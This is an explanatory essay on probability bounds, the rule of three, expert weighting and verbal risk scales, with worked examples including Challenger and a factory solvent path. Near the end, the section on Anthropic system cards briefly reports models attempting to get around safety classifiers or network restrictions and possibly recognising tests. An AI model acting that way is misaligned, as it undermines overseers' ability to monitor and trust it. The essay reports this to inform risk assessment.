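Whether a range of 0.24% to 17% helps a factory manager depends on what he has to decide. If he would build a second wall for any risk above 0.1% a year, he can go ahead, because the whole range is above that threshold. If his threshold is 5%, the range doesn't settle the matter. The single estimate of 3.1% doesn't settle it either, because it rests on the same unmeasured links.

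### When nobody knows how the events are connected

Records seldom give conditional probabilities. A maintenance log records how often the waterworks' monitors break down, but not how often they break down in years when the tank leaks. So suppose now that each 0.5 is the overall probability, in any year, of a condition that could arise on its own: the tank leaks, the wall has a gap, the response crew is short-handed, the monitors break down, or the river runs too low to dilute a spill.

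If the five events are independent, the probability that all of them happen in the same year is 3.1%. If one hard winter causes them all, they always happen together, and the probability is 50%. If the factory mends the wall in exactly the years when the tank leaks, the probability is zero. An analyst who knows nothing about how the events are connected can say only that the probability is between 0% and 50%.

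These are the *Fréchet bounds*. For n events with overall probabilities a₁ to aₙ, they are

max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

The upper bound holds because the events can't all happen more often than the rarest of them does. The lower bound comes from adding up the chances that each event doesn't happen. The chance that at least one doesn't happen can't exceed that sum, so the chance that they all happen is at least 1 minus the sum. Here the sum is 2.5, which is more than 1, so the lower bound is zero. If each event had a probability of 0.9, the sum would be 0.5, and all five would happen together between 50% and 90% of the time. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no narrower bounds are possible without information about dependence.

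The upper bound is a useful check on the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated a 1 in a billion chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. A single rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the single-rod data did not rule out the same chance for all three, a probability 100,000 times the study's estimate.

Bounds are sometimes so wide that they rule nothing out. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) analyses a fault tree for a pressurised tank. When each input is a simple range and the analyst assumes nothing about dependence, the probability of failure lies between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 5,200, which may be good enough. A second version uses p-boxes to find how sure the analyst can be that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 10,000. If she keeps some assumptions about dependence, she can be at least 88% sure. If she drops them all,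 the bounds on her confidence run from 0% to 100%.

An answer of "0 to 1" can't guide a decision, but it shows that the 88% depended on those assumptions, which an engineer can check. Often she will at least know the direction of the dependence. If the five conditions at the factory can only make one another more likely, the bottom of the range rises from 0 to 3.1%. If they can only make one another less likely, the top falls from 50% to 3.1%. A single rare condition also limits the probability of the entire path. If the wall has a gap in only one year out of 1,000, the five conditions can't coincide more often than that, however hard the winters are.

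Regulators use the same reasoning to combine judgements without asking how they are related. In *Risks for animal and human health*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) did so for polychlorinated naphthalenes, a group of chemicals found in feed and food. In a simplified case, experts might be 95% sure that people's exposure is below one level and 95% sure that the harmful dose is above another. The chance that at least one of these judgements is wrong is then at most 10%, so the regulator can be at least 90% sure of both. EFSA repeated its calculation for every combination of three exposure experts and three toxicologists. It accepts that its bounds are much wider than a refined analysis would give, and uses them when they are good enough for the decision. According to EFSA's guidance, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the advantage is clearest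 where a full probabilistic analysis would be too difficult.

The Fréchet bounds hold under any form of dependence, but they can fail if an input probability is wrong. If the waterworks tests its monitors only in good weather, the failure rate in its log will be lower than the rate over the whole year, and bounds calculated from it will be wrong too.

### What a clean record can rule out

A factory that has run for 30 years without poisoning anybody has some evidence about the whole path at once. If the chance of a poisoning is p each year, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time solves

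(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the result is a 95% upper bound. For 30 years it is about 10% a year, which cuts off the top of the 0.24% to 17% range. It also covers poisoning by any route, including the lorry on the bridge that the map left out.

The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) counts 24 successful Space Shuttle flights before *Challenger* and its crew were lost on 28 January 1986. With 95% confidence, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5%, on the probability of a loss per flight. The rule works best for records longer than 30 flights, and solving the equation exactly gives 11.7%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* has a version for higher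 confidence levels, which gives a bound of about 17% at 99%.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely they thought a shuttle was to be lost on any given launch. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

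| Chance of loss on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 8.5 (the upper bound) | 5% |

The shuttle's flight record was little help in choosing between the managers' figure and the engineers'. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a failure to support the managers' 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, and it had been flying about five a year, so the managers must have based their figure on something else. Feynman found a NASA document arguing that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

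He put more trust in the record of other solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed in nearly 2,900 flights. Leaving out the early failures of new designs, the failure rate was about 1 in 50. Special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but the shuttle had two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the chance that one would fail.

He estimated the risk from the shuttle's main engines using their record of failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance was 1 in 500 per engine per flight. NASA's managers put the engine risk at 1 in 100,000 as well.

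The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and comparable, and Feynman gave reasons to doubt that the flights were. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The amount of erosion varied, and nobody understood why. Officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were safe. They claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. No shuttle had been lost on those flights, but the damaged seals were precursors like those Minarick and Kukielka had counted at nuclear plants.

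The 12% bound was loose, but it was not far above the risk NASA later estimated for the early flights using 30 years of flight history. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, so in that respect, at least, the flights were comparable after all. Published figures from the study differ slightly. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 (about 8%) for the first flight, while collectSPACE reported 1 in 9 (about 11%) for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If the higher figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely.

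Those estimates benefit from hindsight. But Benjamin and colleagues also calculate that a detailed risk analysis just before the *Challenger* flight would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, mainly because it would have missed dangers that became clear only after the accidents. An upper limit based only on the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* was lost would have included the true risk.

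However, an upper bound can be much higher than the best estimate. Drug regulators apply the rule of three to side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more frequent than they are. A trial of 300 people gives a bound of 1% for every side effect that nobody reported, however implausible. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, a laboratory that never tests its staff may record no infections even if some occur. The rule also offers little reassurance about a new AI system, because years without a catastrophe under older, weaker systems are not trials of the new one.

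### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The methods above allow for poor data, but they take the analyst's reasoning for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

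P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The two terms are then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the one in a billion more precise would change nothing.

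Flaws in an analysis matter most when the calculated probability is tiny. For the solvent path, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong raises the probability from 3.1% to 3.2% at most. A map drawn in an afternoon deserves more doubt than that. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of being badly wrong, and nobody can say what the risk would be in that case, the range widens from 0.24–17% to 0.22–25%.

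Retraction rates offer one way to judge whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of a flaw in a careful scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for a nuclear test and got 15, because their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

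Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that could consume the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by the physicists Giddings and Mangano used three arguments in sequence. Such black holes should decay at once. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and those created by cosmic rays would already have posed the same danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

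Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure could be right if the physics is right, but using it as the overall probability would require extraordinary confidence. Even if the analysis had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁶.

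Ord and colleagues ask how low the risk must be to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low, and thought the safety report should not settle the question.

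The weak point of this reasoning is P(X | not A), which is close to a pure guess. A proof that something is safe can be flawed even when the thing is safe, as their own example shows. The safety case for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that anyone alive to look would find that the Earth had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. The same problem undermines the rule of three for any event that would leave nobody to count it. But their corrected argument gave a limit of one in a trillion per year, lower than the two in a billion from an influential earlier analysis.

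Someone who refuses to guess P(X | not A) has to let it range from 0 to 1. The report's one in a billion then becomes a range from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Critics could call so wide a range useless, or say that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two possibilities cancel. A related worry is that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify banning almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* case, replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

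The range also shows that further work would be most useful in checking the argument or finding another. If a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still one in 1,000, flaws add only one in a billion to the total probability. But if both arguments depend on the same untested theory, the chance that both are flawed could be as high as one in 1,000, the Fréchet upper bound, and the second argument would then not lower the total.

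## Deciding and reporting with a range of probabilities

The solvent map gives the factory manager a probability range of 0.24% to 17% a year. He has to decide what to do, and may have to explain his decision to the people downstream.

### The threshold for a precaution

Suppose a poisoning would cost $20 million in treatment, compensation and cleaning up, and that a second wall would prevent 80% of poisonings by this path. On average, the wall pays for itself if

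p × 0.8 × $20 million > yearly cost of the wall

where p is the yearly probability of the path. Dividing the cost by $16 million gives the threshold, the probability above which the manager should build. The table shows it for three prices a builder might quote.

| Yearly cost of the wall | Threshold | Range of 0.24% to 17% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 0.1% | All above | Build |
| $800,000 | 5% | On both sides | Unsettled |
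| $4.8 million | 30% | All below | Don't build |

If the probability is between 0.24% and 17%, the wall would prevent between about $39,000 and $2.7 million of harm a year. It is therefore worth building at the lowest price, which is below that range, but not at the highest, which is above it. A better estimate of the five links could change the decision only at the middle price.

The lorry on the bridge doesn't matter when deciding whether to build a wall around the tank, because the wall would not stop solvent from the lorry. But a missing route does matter when judging a precaution that would block it, such as better monitors at the waterworks, which would catch solvent from any source.

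### Finding the link worth measuring

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs of a calculation to see how much the result changes. Rougier recommends it for probabilities that are hard to specify. The simplest version changes one link at a time, but the analyst should also try combinations, because they can change the decision. With the other four links at 0.5, raising any one link from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the path's probability from 1.9% to 4.4%. This range is below 5%, which might suggest that the manager can safely refuse to pay $800,000. With two links at 0.7 and the other three at 0.5, however, the probability is 6.1%.

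A link can have a large effect on the answer and still not be worth measuring. The *value of information* is the improvement in a decision that the manager can expect from learning something before he makes it. Suppose the analyst can be more specific about three of the links, each of which still averages 0.5:

| Link | Possible values | Resulting path probability | Value of measuring it |
|---|---|---|---|
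| Solvent gets past the wall | 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.6% or 5.6% | $50,000 |
| Waterworks misses it | 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | 1.9% or 4.4% | Nothing |
| People drink enough to fall ill | 0.02 (4% chance) or 0.52 (96% chance) | 0.1% or 3.3% | Nothing |

Without any tests, the path has a probability of 3.1% and the manager won't build a second wall for $800,000. If a test puts the first of these links at 0.9, the probability rises to 5.6%. The wall would then prevent $900,000 of harm, for a net gain of $100,000. That result has an even chance of occurring, so a perfect test is worth up to $50,000 for one year's decision. Measuring the last link would narrow the range the most, because it has the largest ratio between its values, but neither result would change the manager's decision.

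Two measurements can also be worth more together than separately. If the link for the response crew is also either 0.3 or 0.7, measuring it alone is worth nothing. But if it is unrelated to the waterworks link, there is a one in four chance that both are 0.7, in which case building the wall would be worth $180,000 more than it costs. Measuring both links is therefore worth $45,000.

These calculations require a probability for each possible value, which an analyst with only a range doesn't have. She can still skip the measurement if no result would change the decision. She should also ask whether more evidence could reduce her uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, distinguish uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which evidence can reduce, from random variation, which it can't. For example, an inspection can reveal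 a crack in the tank's wall but not the year in which the tank will leak.

The same reasoning applies to repeating the $1.9 million trial of AI help in the laboratory. If developers would install the same safeguards whatever the result, a repeat would have no value for that decision. It could still help a government decide how much to spend on screening DNA orders.

### Weighting experts by their record

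When nobody can measure a link, its range depends on which experts the analyst asks and how much weight she gives each one. SaferAI weighted its nine cybersecurity experts equally, including those whose answers seemed careless. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It first tests the experts on questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

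For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, then over 20 questions the true value should fall in the lowest interval about once, in each of the middle two about nine times, and in the highest about once.

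A statistical test gives each expert an accuracy score, which is the probability that someone who judged her own uncertainty perfectly would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose answers split 1, 9, 9, 1 scores the maximum of 1. An expert whose answers split 4, 6, 6, 4 was surprised eight times instead of twice and scores about 0.006.

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added a second score for informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even if the second expert is twice as informative as the first, her weight is only about 1% of the total, because accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness scores. The method gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, which the analyst sets so that the combined judgement scores as well as possible.

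The method has a better validation record than most ways of combining experts. Early comparisons with equal weighting overstated its advantage, because analysts often tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, instead set the weights on 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

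They had a higher product of the two scores because their ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but the ranges were also somewhat less accurate. That may be a good trade-off for a best estimate, but it's doubtful for an analyst who wants an upper bound on a catastrophe, where a range that is too narrow is most harmful.

Critics also object that the test questions may not resemble the question the analyst cares about. Cross-validation can't rule this out, since it tests the weights on more questions of the same kind. The objection is weak for ransomware, where experts could be tested on last year's payments and recovery costs, but strong for AI taking power from humanity. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so weighting by accuracy would have done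 little to settle who was right about extinction.

### When the threshold is inside the range

At $800,000 a year, the solvent range doesn't show whether to build the wall. People who study such decisions disagree about what to do next.

One view is that the manager should use a single best probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. The strongest argument for this is that he can't avoid acting as if he had one. If he refuses to build, he is acting as if the probability were below 5%. Stating the figure and using it everywhere also keeps his decisions consistent, so that he doesn't pay $800,000 to prevent some harm in one building and refuse to pay $100,000 to prevent the same harm in another.

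The main objection is that the best probability may be arbitrary. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every link gives 3.1%, the midpoint of the range is 8.5%, and the geometric mean of its ends is 2%. The manager should build if he uses 8.5%, but not if he uses 3.1% or 2%, and he knows nothing about the factory that would justify choosing one figure over the others.

In *robust decision making*, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, the analyst starts with the options and tests each one across the whole range of probabilities to find the conditions in which it does badly. The analyst then tries to design an option that does acceptably throughout the range. Suppose the factory could install an automatic shut-off valve that costs $200,000 a year and prevents half the poisonings. For each precaution, the table shows its cost plus the expected cost of the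 poisonings it fails to prevent. An option's *regret* is this total minus the total for the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Total at 0.24% | Total at 17% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.05 million | $3.4 million | $1.9 million |
| Valve | $0.22 million | $1.9 million | $0.4 million |
| Second wall | $0.81 million | $1.5 million | $0.8 million |

The valve has the lowest expected cost for any probability between 2% and 10%, so the choice between the three best guesses hardly matters any more. Even at the ends of the range, where another option is better, the valve is close to the best. The best argument for the approach is that looking for another option can be more productive than refining the estimate.

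However, the result can depend on the ends of the range, which are often the least reliable numbers in the analysis. If the top were 25% instead of 17%, the wall would have the smallest maximum regret. An analyst who adds an extreme case as a precaution may therefore determine the choice unintentionally. Someone also has to define "acceptable", and the people who drink the water may disagree with the factory's owners about it.

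The third view is to act on the hazard alone. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The argument is strongest when the harm can't be undone and the evidence would come too late to prevent it, since a precaution that proves unnecessary can still be lifted. American restrictions on dangerous virus research follow this approach.

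However, precautions have hazards too. If the factory replaces its solvent with a flammable one, a rule based only on hazards would forbid both solvents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict version of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. The Rio wording avoids this by requiring measures to be cost-effective, but nobody can compare costs with benefits without at least a rough idea of the probability.

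For a cheap precaution, such as restricting sunbeds, the threshold is so low that almost any plausible probability exceeds it, and all three views lead to the same recommendation. For a costly precaution, the manager should first look for a better option or a useful measurement. If he finds neither, he has to use a best guess, and he should say that the decision depended on it.

### Numbers, ranges, bands and words

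A single number is the easiest report to use because the reader can compare it directly with a threshold. But it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. For example, the figures for asteroid 2024 YR4 and the solvent path are both 3.1%, even though they rest on different amounts of evidence.

Leaving out the spread can also hide a risk altogether. Wilson and colleagues describe a hiring tool that counts as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If the expected ratio is 85%, the tool appears to pass, but the more the ratio varies, the more often it will fall below 80%. In their survey of research on the fairness of hiring tools, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

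A range shows more of the uncertainty than a single probability does. Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing the range with familiar events. For example, an analyst who puts the chance of a false answer from an AI model at 25% to 50% thinks a false answer is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than getting heads in one toss. Wilson and colleagues also recommend stating whether the knowledge behind the figures is strong, moderate or weak.

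An order-of-magnitude band, such as "between 1% and 10%", is good enough for screening hazards but can be too wide near a threshold. The manager's 5% falls inside that band, and the full solvent range extends below 1% and above 10%.

Words are the easiest way to report a probability, but they are also the hardest to interpret. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the report, later asked his colleagues what probability they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

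The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, deals with this by defining its words. These are the main terms on its likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
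| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high". The rating depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree, and the IPCC warns readers not to treat it as a probability. The solvent path would be rated "unlikely", with low confidence. Its range extends to 17%, which is too high for "very unlikely".

The panel's 2021 report shows why two scales are useful. For very high greenhouse gas emissions, it gives a likely rise in sea level of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. It adds, with low confidence and without assigning a likelihood, that a rise approaching two metres can't be ruled out. The higher figure is based partly on a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to combine the judgements of 22 ice-sheet experts. With only one scale, the panel would have had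 to omit that possibility or give it a probability that few of its authors would have defended.

Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a report defines them. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on readers in 24 countries and found that people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers appeared in the same sentence. The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for catastrophes, because its lowest category includes both 1% and one in a billion. For an accident that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 at the first probability and 0.001 at the second.

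### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's system cards

AI developers also describe the risk of catastrophe in words. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and safety tests, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". Alignment risk here is the risk of serious harm from an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview had given the same rating in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rated the risk "low".

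The Opus 5 card's section on alignment risk and the summary of the Opus 5.5 card both rate the risk in words, without a number. The earlier card refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, and the later one to "catastrophic harm from misalignment", so the two ratings may not cover quite the same harm.

The change came in August, after Anthropic's models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported it as an increase in the company's estimate of the risk. Anthropic's card for two other models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, said the new rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Both accounts can be right, because when someone becomes less sure that a probability is tiny, its average goes up, as it did for the reactor study when its error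 bounds widened. But a reader can't tell from "low" how much of the change was in the best guess and how much was in the confidence behind it, which the IPCC would have reported separately.

An undefined scale also makes mistakes hard to notice. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had "low" in its summary and "very low" in the section being summarized, until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Either word would have looked plausible to a reader who saw only that one.

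The cards do contain numbers, but for narrower questions. During internal use of Opus 5, attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to enter a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This measured frequency is useful, but nobody knows how to convert it into a probability of catastrophe, because the links between a minor breach and a disaster haven't been measured. The best defence of Anthropic's choice of words is that a precise figure would suggest knowledge the company doesn't have.

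Readers can inspect the argument behind the rating more easily than the rating itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into claims, one of which is that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across its behaviour without the company knowing. Four supporting claims use weaker terms, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could undermine more than one of the four claims at once.

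Outsiders have challenged such arguments without needing a number. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for that risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* makes a similar criticism of the "very low" alignment rating for an earlier model, while stressing that this doesn't show the model is unsafe. Both criticisms address whether the evidence supports the rating, but they can't establish whether the rating is true, because no rate of harm would clearly contradict "very low".

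A range of probabilities would commit Anthropic to more without requiring false precision. Anthropic could say, for example, that it estimates the yearly probability of a defined harm at between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, with low confidence. A government that would tolerate one in 100 could accept the risk, if it trusted the range, and one that would tolerate only one in a million could reject it. A government whose limit was one in 10,000 would know it needed more evidence.
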